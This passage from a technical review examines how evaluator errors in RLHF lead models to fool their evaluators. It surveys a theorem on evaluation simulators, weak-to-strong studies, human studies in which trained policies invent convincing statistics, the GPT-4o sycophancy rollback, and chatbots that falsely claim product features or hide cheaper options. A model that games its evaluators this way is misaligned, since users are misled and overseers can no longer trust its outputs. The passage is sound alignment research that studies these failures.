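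Theorem 5.2 covers the case where the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere. If the training method is indifferent between AIs that are robustly capable in training, it may produce an evaluation simulator instead of an honest AI. The proof compares two goals, giving the true answer and matching the evaluator. Both make the same behaviour optimal in training, so the rewards cannot show which one the AI has learned.

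Friedl and colleagues call a method "indifferent" between two AIs if, for all the developers know, it could produce either. Under that definition the conclusion is close to the premise, because developers who cannot rule out the simulator cannot be certain of getting the honest AI. The result is useful because it shows that even perfect feedback doesn't rule out the simulator. The theorem gives no probability that training will produce one.

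The paper's abstract makes the stronger claim that no feedback-based method that depends only on the AI's behaviour is certain to produce an honest AI. The theorem does not establish this for methods that are not indifferent. Actual training starts from a pretrained model, and some policies are much easier to reach from there than others that earn the same reward.

It is unclear whether this favours honesty. Christiano, Cotra and Xu considered arguments on both sides. Reporting something the AI has already worked out could take less computation than simulating a person's reasoning about it. But the AI would also have to translate its own concepts into human ones, and that could become more complicated as the AI's understanding grows, while simulating a person would not. Friedl and colleagues leave out this difficulty by assuming that the AI and its developers describe the world with the same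 variables.

Developers can also add training questions that the engineer gets wrong but the developers can answer, such as questions about programs in which they planted bugs. If they reward the correct answers, an AI that simulates the engineer loses reward. However, an AI that predicts the verdict of the whole process, including the developers' list of planted bugs, still earns full reward, even though it would fail on bugs that neither the engineer nor the developers know about.

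Some evidence suggests that methods can do better by examining a model's internal activations. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2024) trained language models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. They trained simple classifiers on the models' activations. The best method recovered 89% of the gap between truthful and untruthful prompts in how well it separated true from false statements, and 75% on questions harder than its training questions. The models therefore still contained information about the right answers when they gave wrong ones. But the team created these errors deliberately, and an AI that learned to simulate its evaluators might store this information differently.

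### Strong models trained on weak labels

Theorem 5.1 predicts that a capable model will reproduce its evaluator's learnable mistakes. The best-known evidence against reading this too literally comes from *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI, 2023), which used a small language model in place of a fallible human evaluator. The researchers trained the small model on correct answers, had it label new examples, and trained a larger model on those labels, mistakes included. They then compared the larger model with an identical one trained on correct labels.

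The measure was the share of the performance gap between the two models that the larger one recovered when trained on the small model's labels. For example, if the small model gets 60% of answers right and the larger one gets 90% right after training on correct labels, the gap is 30 percentage points. A larger model that gets 75% right after training on the small model's labels has recovered half of it.

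On language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when a model of roughly GPT-2's ability supplied the labels. This rose to nearly 80% with an extra term in the training objective that encouraged GPT-4 to stay confident in its own answers when they disagreed with the labels. Larger models also agreed less with the labelling model's errors than smaller ones did, although they had more capacity to imitate those errors.

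This is consistent with the theorem because GPT-4 did not learn to predict the labels perfectly. It already had the knowledge it needed for these tasks, and a short period of training was enough for the model to use it. In some runs, accuracy peaked and then fell as the model learned more of its supervisor's errors with further training, as we would expect from the theorem.

The results were much weaker for reward models, the case closest to RLHF. When a small model supplied the preferences, the larger reward model usually recovered only about 10% of the gap. Burns and colleagues also warned that human errors may be easier to imitate than a small model's errors, because future models will have learned from large amounts of human text.

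Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024) explain part of the improvement in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. They study the prediction of numbers, measure error by squared differences, and assume that the strong model can represent the truth and that its possible predictions form a convex set, meaning that any average of two of them is also possible. With enough data,

strong model's error ≤ weak model's error − strong model's disagreement with the weak labels

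If the weak model's error is 0.10 and the strong model's predictions differ from its labels by 0.03, the strong model's error is at most 0.10 − 0.03 = 0.07. If the strong model can fit the labels perfectly, this formula guarantees no improvement. The strong model therefore removes errors it cannot easily express, such as random ones. An error that follows a simple rule is easy to fit and tends to survive. For example, if an engineer always approves programs with neat comments, a strong model can learn that rule from very few labels.

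Horter and colleagues' experiment with biased labels was an extreme case. The model could answer many of the questions correctly before training, but training on a consistent majority of wrong labels made it get almost all of them wrong.

A strong model is also unlikely to correct mistakes it shares with its supervisor. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found that strong models gained more from weak labels when the two models had learned different things, and that models' mistakes were becoming more similar as their capabilities increased. If an AI evaluator and the model it trains both miss the same timing bug, the evaluator's label will be wrong and the model will have no basis for correcting it.

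## Measuring evaluators' errors and confidence

To predict what training will do, researchers need to know how often real evaluators approve incorrect outputs and how confident they are when they do. Researchers measure this by giving evaluators outputs already known to be correct or incorrect and checking their verdicts.

### The procedure

The tasks must be hard for the evaluators to judge but have answers that someone can establish. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) suggests two sources of such tasks. One is problems that experts can judge easily and non-experts can't. Experts supply the answer key, and non-experts act as the evaluators. The other is finished research projects whose results appeared after the AI's training data ended.

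The test should place evaluators under the same limits as their actual job. If they normally get a report and three minutes, they should get the same in the test. Giving them an hour and access to the database would measure how good their feedback could be, not how good the feedback used in training is.

Evaluators record a verdict and a confidence, and how they are paid affects the confidence they state. Under a proper scoring rule, evaluators expect to earn the most by stating their real belief. One such rule deducts the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. An evaluator who thinks an answer is 70% likely to be correct expects to lose 0.21 by saying 70%, 0.25 by saying 50% and 0.30 by saying 100%.

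Researchers then calculate the false positive and false negative rates separately, and check what share of evaluators' answers was correct at each level of confidence. Estimating the false positive rate precisely takes many incorrect outputs. If evaluators approve 40 out of 100 incorrect outputs, the 95% confidence interval for the rate runs from about 30% to 50%. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 40% to 50%, researchers need about 385 incorrect outputs before training and as many after it. If only 5% of a policy's outputs are incorrect, evaluators would have to judge about 7,700 outputs both before and after training.

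Most studies therefore add incorrect outputs. But evaluators who see many errors, or who hear that half the answers are wrong, may become more suspicious than they would be at work.

Finally, because training changes which errors the policy makes, the researchers repeat the measurement on the trained policy's outputs without telling evaluators which policy produced them.

### Approval and correctness before and after training

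Wen and colleagues made this comparison in 2024 with two small models. Llama-2-7B answered two-choice questions on passages of about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words) and argued for its answers. Deepseek-Coder-7B wrote Python programs. Each programming problem had an average of 34 tests, and a program counted as correct if it passed all the tests for its problem.

Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes for each answer. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes for each program and could run it on their own tests. The team had hired 45 readers and 20 students and removed those who were careless, cheated or simply agreed with the model, so less carefully chosen evaluators might do worse. Each group judged the policy's outputs on 250 questions, both before and after the policy was trained with PPO.

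The team trained the question-answering policy separately with two reward models, a task-specific one that learned from people's judgements of similar arguments and a general one that learned from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots' answers. For programming, the reward was 1 if a program passed the two easiest tests, because evaluators in a pilot study had written only 2.4 simple tests per program on average. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with the evaluators' verdicts, nearly as high as the 0.63 between evaluators.

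| | Questions, task-specific reward | Questions, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Evaluators' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| False positive rate | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three. The team calculated the false positive rates only on questions that the policy got wrong both before and after training, so the increase is not due to a different set of questions. After training with the task-specific reward, evaluators were wrong more often than chance. If about half the answers were correct, the approval-rate gap J fell from roughly 0.14 to −0.17.

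The evaluators used the full three minutes on the questions both times, and spent slightly longer on the trained policy's programs than on the earlier ones (558 seconds against 540), so laziness does not explain the extra errors. The error rate rose for 71% to 90% of evaluators, depending on the setting, which means the increase did not come from a few gullible people.

Before training, the policy's arguments for wrong answers often contradicted themselves or cited irrelevant evidence. After training, they were more consistent, and some contained invented statistics that sounded convincing. The trained policy's incorrect programs were also harder to read, so evaluators relied more on their own tests. One program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set.

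Evaluators stated their confidence as 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%, and anything above 50% counted as approval. After the model was trained, they approved more wrong answers to the reading questions with 100% confidence. For programs, the increase in wrong approvals was mainly at 75% confidence.

Wen and colleagues warn against treating these figures as probabilities, because they paid evaluators in a way that discouraged answering "unsure". For programs, a verdict given at full confidence earned $9 if correct and $1 if incorrect, a verdict given at 75% earned $4 or $2, and "unsure" earned $2. Claiming full confidence therefore always paid best on average. Even an evaluator with only an even chance of being right could expect $5 for claiming it, compared with $3 for claiming 75% and $2 for answering "unsure". The shift after training is still informative because the payments stayed the same.

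As a control, the team also trained policies using true correctness as the reward. Correctness rose, and the false positive rate increased much less, which suggests that the flawed rewards caused most of the damage.

### Problems with the training setup

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later examined the code and argued, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, that the training was unrealistic. The software cut passages to fewer than 500 tokens before the policy received them. In their check, GPT-4o classified about 86–88% of the questions as unanswerable from the shortened passages. The reward model received the question, the two answers and the argument, but no passage. Neither model usually had enough information to determine which answer was right, so training could make the policy more persuasive but was unlikely to make it more accurate.

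Chandna and colleagues reran the version with the general reward, using full passages, the newer Llama 3.1 and a prompt that asked for reasoning before the answer. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% as the reward increased. When they kept the newer model but withheld the text again, accuracy stayed close to chance but did not fall as the reward rose. The missing text explains why the policy failed to improve, but may not fully explain the original result. They did not repeat the human study, so it is unknown whether false positives would still have increased while accuracy improved.

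Another version of the critique, *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF?*, includes a reply from Wen and colleagues. They say that cutting long inputs is common in reinforcement learning software, and that they deliberately withheld the passage from the task-specific reward model to represent people who have no time to check a long text. This aim is reasonable, but the reward model could not look up a quotation in the passage, as a reader with three minutes still can.

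The programming result is less affected. The software cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions, but the critics say they would be somewhat surprised if this accounted for most of the effect. The study is therefore good evidence that people's false positive rate can rise by about 20 points when the reward can't detect correctness, but it does not show how large the rise would be in a well-built training run.

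### Studies of people from 2025 and 2026

Few later studies measure people's errors on outputs they can't fully check, and none of those described here compared evaluators before and after training. The studies that name their models used older ones, such as GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1.

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) separated the two kinds of error most clearly in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*. They asked 125 high-school graduates, 25 in each of five groups, to judge DeepSeek R1's answers to problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Each person saw eight answers, four of them wrong, and earned a bonus for each correct verdict.

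| What participants saw | Correct answers approved | Incorrect answers approved |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Answer and the model's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Answer and a summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Answer and an argument for it | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Answer and arguments for and against it | 67.7% | 46.9% |

In every group, participants approved about half of the incorrect answers. Each figure in the last column is based on about 100 judgements and has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, so the differences between groups may be due to chance. With the full reasoning, people approved 15 points more of the correct answers and no more of the incorrect ones. These figures don't support Palod and colleagues' conclusion that showing the model's reasoning makes people accept its answers whether or not they are correct.

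Among participants who saw only the answer, accuracy also varied with familiarity. Those who said they knew how to solve the problem judged the answer correctly 80% of the time, while those who said they could not solve it were right 47% of the time, about as often as by guessing.

Palod and colleagues also report "false trust", the share of approved answers that were wrong, which was 47% for the group that saw only the answer. Like calibration, it depends on the policy. If 90% of the answers had been correct, the same approval rates for correct and wrong answers would have given a false trust of 9%.

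Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, tested whether people can improve on a model they know to be right most of the time. Each of 192 participants answered four questions on law, medicine and the constructed language Lojban, first alone and then after talking to an older GPT model. The model's own answers were right on three of the four. Participants were 55% accurate alone and 71% accurate with help, significantly below the 75% they would have scored by copying the model's answers.

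The participants had some ability to detect errors. They moved towards the model's answer by 1.51 in log-odds when it was right and by 0.80 when it was wrong. Someone who began at 50% confidence would end at 82% if the answer was right and 69% if it was wrong. In a second study, Recchia and colleagues let people research the model's answers online, and these people became more confident in the answers even when they were wrong.

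The wording of an answer can also make people trust it too much. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025), 45 bilingual participants per language decided whether to rely on an AI's answer or look it up. GPT-4o was wrong in 11–16% of the answers it worded confidently, depending on the language. The paper multiplies this error rate by how often people relied on such wording, and estimates that they would rely on a wrong answer for 7–12% of confidently worded answers. This assumes that people rely on wrong answers as readily as on right ones, which may not be true if they know something about the subject.

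Two further studies suggest that feeling sure, or deciding quickly, is a poor sign of accuracy. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025), participants were more confident in their own answers when the AI's answer was wrong (an average rating of 5.10) than when it was right (4.82). They also spent less time on the questions the AI got wrong, possibly because those questions had tempting wrong answers. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) reports that people who checked AI-generated answers with the help of an AI's explanation decided quickly but relied on it too much and became less accurate, especially when the answers were long.

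### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Ordinary users' feedback can cause similar problems. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made it sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI completed the release on 25 April and began restoring the previous version three days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This signal is often useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer agreeable responses. OpenAI believes the update's changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

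OpenAI's standard test results generally looked good, but none of the tests it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. It also gave the update to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. OpenAI judges such trials by thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, so this one largely measured the same approval that the new reward encouraged. The trial had no answer key to show when users had approved a bad response. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because users had reacted well, and later called this the wrong decision.

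The account gives only limited support for the claim that thumbs ratings caused the sycophancy. The update also changed how the model used memory and more recent data. OpenAI calls its explanation an "early assessment" and writes that each change "may have played a part". It doesn't describe the obvious test, a comparison between versions trained with and without the ratings. The company's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said more directly that the update "focused too much on short-term feedback". That explanation is plausible given what we know about approval as a reward. The case is stronger evidence that a trial based on users' approval can miss a fault that becomes obvious within days.

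### When the answer key is wrong

Errors in the answer key can look like errors by the evaluators, especially if the policy is usually right. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 outputs are correct, and that the key mislabels 5% of the correct outputs and 5% of the incorrect ones. Then 45 correct outputs are marked incorrect and 5 incorrect outputs are marked correct, so the key has 140 outputs marked incorrect in total. An evaluator who never makes a mistake will approve 45 of those 140, and so appear to have a false positive rate of 32%.

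Researchers should therefore check a sample of the answer key by hand. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) had an AI insert errors into good answers, then checked a sample of the results. The answers had become wrong in 92% of 64 technical cases but in only 59% of 32 pieces of creative writing, so the team left creative writing out of its main results.

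The same team used an AI to label whether a revised answer fixed the problem a user had complained about, and compared its labels with people's. Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, was 0.81 for the inserted errors and only 0.24 for complaints from real conversations. The paper also reports that when only one of two revisions by a large model had fixed a real user's complaint, an AI judge preferred that revision just 34% of the time. The low kappa for real complaints weakens this striking result, because those labels determined which revision counted as the fixed one.

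Sometimes people can't agree on an answer key. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026), human annotators found it hard to decide whether AI agents had complied with their policies. Four automatic evaluators matched the final human labels 60–67% of the time, less than the 69% that a rule of always answering "compliant" would have matched.

### AI judges in place of people

Because human studies are slow and expensive, many researchers use AI judges instead. An AI judge is a useful stand-in for a person only if it makes the same mistakes, and several studies suggest that it often doesn't.

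*When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* reports that an AI judge, asked whether agents had completed their tasks correctly, approved 39.9% of the failures but rejected only 1.8% of the successes. The judge could observe only part of 57 of the 120 records because they exceeded the length limit on its input.

An AI judge can be a poor model of human evaluators because it is more accurate than they are. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), AI judges that imitated people's backgrounds and beliefs heard two AIs debate claims about COVID-19, then judged the claims with 78.5% accuracy, compared with 70.1% for human judges. A developer who used these AI judges to estimate how often people make errors would predict a rate of 21.5%, when the human rate was 29.9%. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports a difference in humans'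 favour, as its title indicates.

Before using AI raters in place of people, *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) sensibly compared three of them with 19 undergraduates on 40 answers to maths problems to find which setup came closest to human judgement. To predict the effects of training, such a comparison should measure false positives and false negatives separately and identify which outputs people get wrong.

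### When several judges share the same errors

Agreement between judges is reassuring only if they make their mistakes independently. Suppose three judges are each wrong about 20% of outputs. If their errors are independent, a unanimous verdict is right 98.5% of the time. If all three are wrong about the same 20%, they always agree, and a unanimous verdict is right only 80% of the time.

Bowkis and colleagues argue that shared errors will be a particular problem when AI agents do safety research. Training agents to win reviewers' approval leaves the mistakes that reviewers miss, and agents built from the same model or trained on the same data are likely to make the same mistakes. Human reviewers also share biases. If ten papers by such agents all conclude that a new AI is safe, they may all depend on one false assumption. Treating the papers as independent evidence would make the AI look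 much safer than they justify. The argument is about future research, and the paper does not measure how strong the effect is.

Measurements of AI judges do show the pattern. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports that the most capable judges were more accurate on RewardBench, a standard set of answer pairs, but that their remaining errors overlapped more. The average correlation between the errors of judges from different companies was 0.42, about the same as between different versions of Google's Gemini (0.40). A standard formula for the number of independent judges that n correlated ones are worth is

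n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

where ρ is the average correlation. Six judges with ρ = 0.42 are worth about 1.9 independent ones, close to the paper's own figure of 1.88. However many such judges one added, they would never be worth more than 1/0.42, or about 2.4. Adding five judges based on openly available models, whose errors overlapped less with those of the first six, raised the paper's figure to 3.83.

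Don-Yehiya and colleagues also found that a model judges answers less accurately when it could not have fixed the error itself. Gemini 3 Flash chose a corrected answer over an uncorrected one in 87.7% of cases where it had been able to fix the error without help, and in 72.2% of cases where it had needed a user's feedback.

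## Changing what evaluators see or how their feedback is used

Measuring evaluators' errors does not correct them. Developers can lower β for suspect comparisons, as Horter and colleagues did, but this only changes how much each judgement counts. They can also try to get better judgements, or give the model information about what is wrong with the existing ones. Four such remedies differ in what they need, what they cost and where they fail.

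| Remedy | What it needs | What it costs | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show evaluators the consequences before they judge | Real outcomes, or a model that predicts them | Waiting, or a simulation for every output | The prediction is wrong or leaves out something important |
| Combine a few informed judgements with many cheap ones | Some evaluators who can find the right answer | Expert time | The informed judgements miss a rare kind of error |
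| Ask specialists only what they can rule out | A fixed list of possible answers, with a specialist for each | Several times as many judgements | The list is long, or specialists rule out correct answers |
| Tell the model which evaluator is judging | A description of how each evaluator errs | Little extra labelling | Nobody knows how the evaluator errs, or the model ignores the description |

### Showing the consequences first

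Liang and colleagues propose reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS), in which the evaluator sees what a conversation with an AI led to before judging it. They simulate the outcomes because waiting for real ones would be slow and would expose people to bad advice. A simulated user talks to a chatbot and makes a decision, a world model predicts what follows, and the evaluator judges the conversation after seeing that prediction. Training then continues as in ordinary RLHF.

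The team tested it on three advice tasks: shopping, choosing a restaurant and choosing an online course. Each conversation concerned three options, each with a price and eight features. The chatbot had a table of these features, while the customer had to ask about them. The table left some features unspecified, so the chatbot could either admit that it didn't know or make something up.

The chatbots were Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, acted as customer, evaluator and world model. For each task it made 11,000 comparisons between the service at two stores, and the team tested the trained chatbots on 1,200 further cases.

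The team scored each customer's decision by its utility, which is −1 for an unsuitable purchase, 0 for no purchase, and, for a suitable purchase, the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price paid. In one case, the customer needed a television with 8K resolution, and two options had it, at $1,438 and $1,860. Buying the cheaper one scores 1 and buying the other scores 0.77. The simulated customers also rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5, and the team rescaled these ratings to run from −1 to 1.

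These are the results for Llama-2-7B on the shopping task:

| Feedback used in training | Algorithm | Satisfaction | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | DPO | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| Immediate | PPO | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Partial hindsight | DPO | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| Partial hindsight | PPO | 0.41 | 0.18 |

Under immediate feedback, satisfaction rose during training while utility fell. Final satisfaction was 0.97, equivalent to 4.94 out of 5, but utility was −0.71, which means at least 71% of customers bought something unsuitable. PPO did more harm than DPO, perhaps because it keeps sampling new answers and so has more chances to find claims that please the evaluator.

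With partial hindsight, the evaluator learned only part of the outcome, such as whether the chosen product met the requirement. Customers were less satisfied but better off. With full hindsight, the evaluator learned the whole outcome, and Liang and colleagues report that satisfaction and utility then matched. Llama-3-8B showed the same contrast between immediate feedback and hindsight when it advised on restaurants and courses.

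The benefit also extended beyond advice to a set of tests for invented facts. Llama-3-8B's average accuracy on these tests was 44% before training, 43% after training on immediate feedback and 50% after training on hindsight, although the training covered only shopping.

Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people online to test two versions of Llama-3-8B, one trained on immediate feedback and the other on partial hindsight. Each person used one version in one shopping scenario, choosing from set questions and reading answers it had generated in advance. They rated the service immediately after making a decision. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement, and everyone rated the service again. After that, buyers decided whether to keep or return the product.

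| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on partial hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| First rating (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Second rating (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first ratings were almost equal, so an ordinary satisfaction survey would have slightly favoured the chatbot that left its customers worse off.

These participants tested finished chatbots and did not provide the feedback used in training. To check whether the simulated evaluator was realistic, the team asked 30 people about each of ten scenarios. The simulated evaluator chose the same store as the majority in all ten. This is encouraging, but with only ten scenarios, the true rate of agreement could be as low as about 70%.

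### Can an AI exploit a wrong prediction?

Liang and colleagues conclude that the chatbot "has no incentive to distort" the world model's predictions, because the errors in those predictions do not depend on what the chatbot says. This is true of the predictions, but the chatbot still influences what the customer buys.

Suppose a shopper needs an 8K television. Television B lacks 8K and television C has it, but the world model gives B a 95% chance of having it and C an 80% chance. If a suitable purchase scores 1 and an unsuitable one −1, the predicted value of buying B is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90, and that of buying C is 0.80 − 0.20 = 0.60. The shopper will buy B only if the chatbot claims that it has 8K. Training therefore rewards the chatbot for falsely claiming that B has 8K, although the shopper would have bought C if told the truth.

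The argument therefore holds only if the world model has no systematic errors that favour the wrong products.

The experiments support the weaker claim that a moderately worse world model is still useful. Using the chatbot's own small model as the world model gave a utility of 0.12 after PPO training, compared with 0.18 for the large world model and −0.71 for immediate feedback. But the shopping task came with a table of every product's features, so predicting an outcome presumably took little more than looking it up. No comparable table exists for medical advice or for software that might fail in a year.

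Partial hindsight also lets the chatbot conceal information. In a failure case from Liang and colleagues, a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks, and two models had them, at $950 and $770. The chatbot trained on partial hindsight said that only the $950 model met the requirement, and the customer bought it. An evaluator who learns only that the purchase was suitable has no reason to object, because the outcome doesn't reveal the cheaper option.

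Training on real outcomes avoids the world model's errors. *Future-as-Label* (2026) trains forecasters on events that have already happened. The model sees only information from before a cut-off date and is rewarded for predicting what actually followed, so nobody has to wait for the outcome. This suits forecasting because a forecast usually doesn't change the event. It is harder to apply to advice, because the record shows only what followed from the choice the person made.

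Developers can also ask users for feedback again later. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) did this with real participants and found that their immediate assessments often differed from their later reflections. The paper suggests that fluent answers make a strong first impression and recommends follow-up questions tied to what people did with the advice. Later ratings can still miss problems, since the dishwasher's owner may be content for years without learning that a cheaper one would have been good enough.

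### A few informed judgements and many cheap ones

Developers can also pay for a small number of reliable judgements and use cheap ones for everything else. Mallen and Belrose (2024), in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, studied how to split a budget between the two. They priced accurate labels at $1 and cheap ones at $0.10, in an imaginary currency. A small language model, Qwen-1.5 0.5B, produced the cheap labels. On tasks with two possible answers, they trained a stronger model, Llama-3 8B, first on cheap labels and then on accurate ones.

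| Budget | Best accuracy | Share of labels that were cheap |
|---|---|---|
| $17 | 60% | 100% |
| $65 | 70% | 100% |
| $257 | 77% | 90% |
| $1,025 | 82% | 30% |
| $4,097 | 87% | 0% |

A small budget buys too few accurate labels to train on, so it is better spent on cheap ones. A developer with a large budget can buy enough accurate labels and doesn't need cheap ones. For budgets in between, a mixture is best. At $257, the best mixture contained about 1,220 cheap labels and 135 accurate ones, with roughly half the money spent on each type. The cheap labels improve the model until it has little more to learn from them, and the accurate ones then improve it further.

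Adding two labelled examples to each prompt also raised accuracy at $65 from 70% to 75%. Buying accurate labels only for the cases where the model was least certain gave 79% at $257, compared with 77%, although the margins of error overlapped. Choosing cases by uncertainty could also miss the most harmful errors. If the cheap evaluators always approve database reports that hide damage, the model will learn to approve such reports with confidence, so no expert will check them.

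Mallen and Belrose tested only small models as cheap labellers, and they say it is unclear how closely their tasks resemble work that is hard for human experts to judge. The best mixture of cheap and accurate labels depends on the model being trained. GPT-4o-mini reached 92% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, after ten accurate examples. A model that can already do a task that well needs very few accurate labels and gains little from cheap ones.

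Training on the two kinds of label in turn does not measure how the cheap labels are wrong. Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, estimate that bias and subtract it. They collect both a human label and an AI label for a small set of pairs, and adjust the training loss as follows:

corrected loss = loss on AI-labelled pairs − (loss with AI labels − loss with human labels)

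where both terms in the brackets come from the pairs with two labels.

The same correction works for a simple average. Suppose an AI judge prefers the longer answer in 70% of 10,000 pairs. On 500 other pairs, the judge also prefers the longer answer 70% of the time, but people prefer it 55% of the time. The estimated bias is 15 percentage points, so the corrected figure is 55%. Pooling all the labels instead would give 69.3%, close to the judge's figure, because there are so few human labels.

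The human labels alone would also give 55%, but with a standard error of 2.2 points. The corrected figure has a standard error of 1.7 points if the judge and the people disagree only on those 15% of pairs. Matching that without the judge would take about 900 human labels instead of 500. But if the judge's labels were the human ones with a random 40% flipped, the corrected figure would have a standard error of 2.9 points, and it would be better to ignore the judge.

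Xia and colleagues tested their method by training a small model to write positive film reviews. They flipped 40% of the labels at random, then restored the correct labels for a fifth of the pairs. After ordinary DPO on the mixed labels, the model's reviews were more positive than the original model's in 83.9% of cases. This rose to 93.3% with the correction and 96.1% with entirely correct labels.

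This is a large improvement, but more data can correct for random flips anyway, so the test provides little evidence about systematic bias. The "human" labels in this task also came from another AI, GPT-4o-mini. The team did not compare the correction with training on the restored fifth alone, which would have shown whether the flipped labels were worth using.

The correction also depends on which outputs people have judged. A bias that affects 1% of pairs will appear in only about five pairs out of 500. If the human-labelled answers came from a different model, Xia and colleagues give more weight to those that resemble the answers in the AI-labelled data, but weighting can't help with a kind of output that people never saw.

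A developer can also decide case by case whether to accept an AI's label or pay an expert, while keeping the overall error below a chosen limit. *Probably Approximately Correct Labels* (2025) reports that on one set of articles, GPT-4o alone saved about 14% of the cost of expert labels and Claude 3.7 Sonnet alone about 8%. Choosing between the two models for each article saved about 42%. However, even if the overall error were limited to 5%, every mistake could fall on the same rare kind of article, and a reward model trained on the labels would learn those mistakes.

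### Asking specialists what they can rule out

For some questions, no single expert knows the answer. Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, point out that experts can still rule out answers in their own field. A cardiologist may not know what is wrong with a patient but may be sure it is not heart disease.

In their procedure, each question has K possible answers, and each answer belongs to one specialist's field. The developer picks a specialist at random and asks whether the answer is the one in that specialist's field. "Yes" identifies the correct answer, while "no" rules out one wrong answer. Let q be the share of ruled-out cases in which the AI had chosen something other than the ruled-out answer. The AI's accuracy is then estimated as

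accuracy = (K − 1)q − (K − 2)

Suppose each question has four possible answers, and a specialist has ruled out one wrong answer on each of 100 questions. The AI answers 70 of them correctly, so it avoids the ruled-out answer on all 70. On the other 30, it gives one of the three wrong answers, which is the ruled-out one about a third of the time, or on 10 questions. The AI therefore avoids the ruled-out answer on 90 questions, so q = 0.9. The estimate is 3 × 0.9 − 2 = 0.7, which matches the AI's actual accuracy even though the developer was not told any of the right answers.

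The estimate is unbiased because the developer picks the specialist at random, which makes every wrong answer equally likely to be ruled out. It is less precise than an estimate from ordinary labels, however. To match the precision of one ordinary label, the procedure needs

1 + (K − 2) / accuracy

rulings. This is about 3.9 in the example, but 71 if there are 16 possible answers and the AI is right only 20% of the time.

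Suppose training on these rulings gives an answer a reward of 1 unless a specialist rules it out. With four options, a correct answer would always receive this reward and an incorrect one would receive it two-thirds of the time, so the approval-rate gap J is one third. With 16 options, it is only one fifteenth. This incentive to answer correctly is weak, but every wrong answer has the same expected reward, so the AI can't increase its reward by making its wrong answers more convincing.

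That advantage disappears if specialists make mistakes. Suppose the developer asks about 400 questions with four options each, so that 100 questions go to the specialist in the right field. If those specialists wrongly say "no" 5% of the time, they will rule out five correct answers, and the estimated accuracy will fall from 70% to about 67%. The formula multiplies any error in q by K − 1, so with 16 options a 1-point error in q changes the estimate by 15 points.

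Yin and colleagues tested the estimator on GPT-5-nano. The model's accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, was 78.0% according to the full answer key. Estimates from 300 rulings averaged 77.0% over three runs, but with a standard deviation of 12.5 points. Combining rulings with ordinary labels, with more weight on the more precise estimate, gave 78.0% and reduced the standard error from 2.4 points with ordinary labels alone to 1.8.

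On Japanese company reports from 16 industries, accuracy was only about 20%. The estimate from rulings alone had a standard error of over 16 percentage points, even with 15 times as many rulings as ordinary labels. Only collecting more reports could make that estimate useful.

They also used the estimated accuracy to guide two automatic systems that design and revise AI workflows. The resulting workflows outperformed hand-designed ones on three benchmarks. The team tried two versions of the score and reported whichever did better, which slightly favours the method. In all these tests, they generated the specialists' rulings from known answers, so the results do not show how often real specialists would be wrong.

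The procedure also needs a list of possible answers, which a database report doesn't have. Yin and colleagues suggest that some open-ended problems can be divided up, as when engineers each confirm that a bug does not come from their own component. Similarly, the staff responsible for each part of the database could check that its records were intact. Someone would still have to notice damage that falls between two people's areas.

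### Telling the model which evaluator is judging

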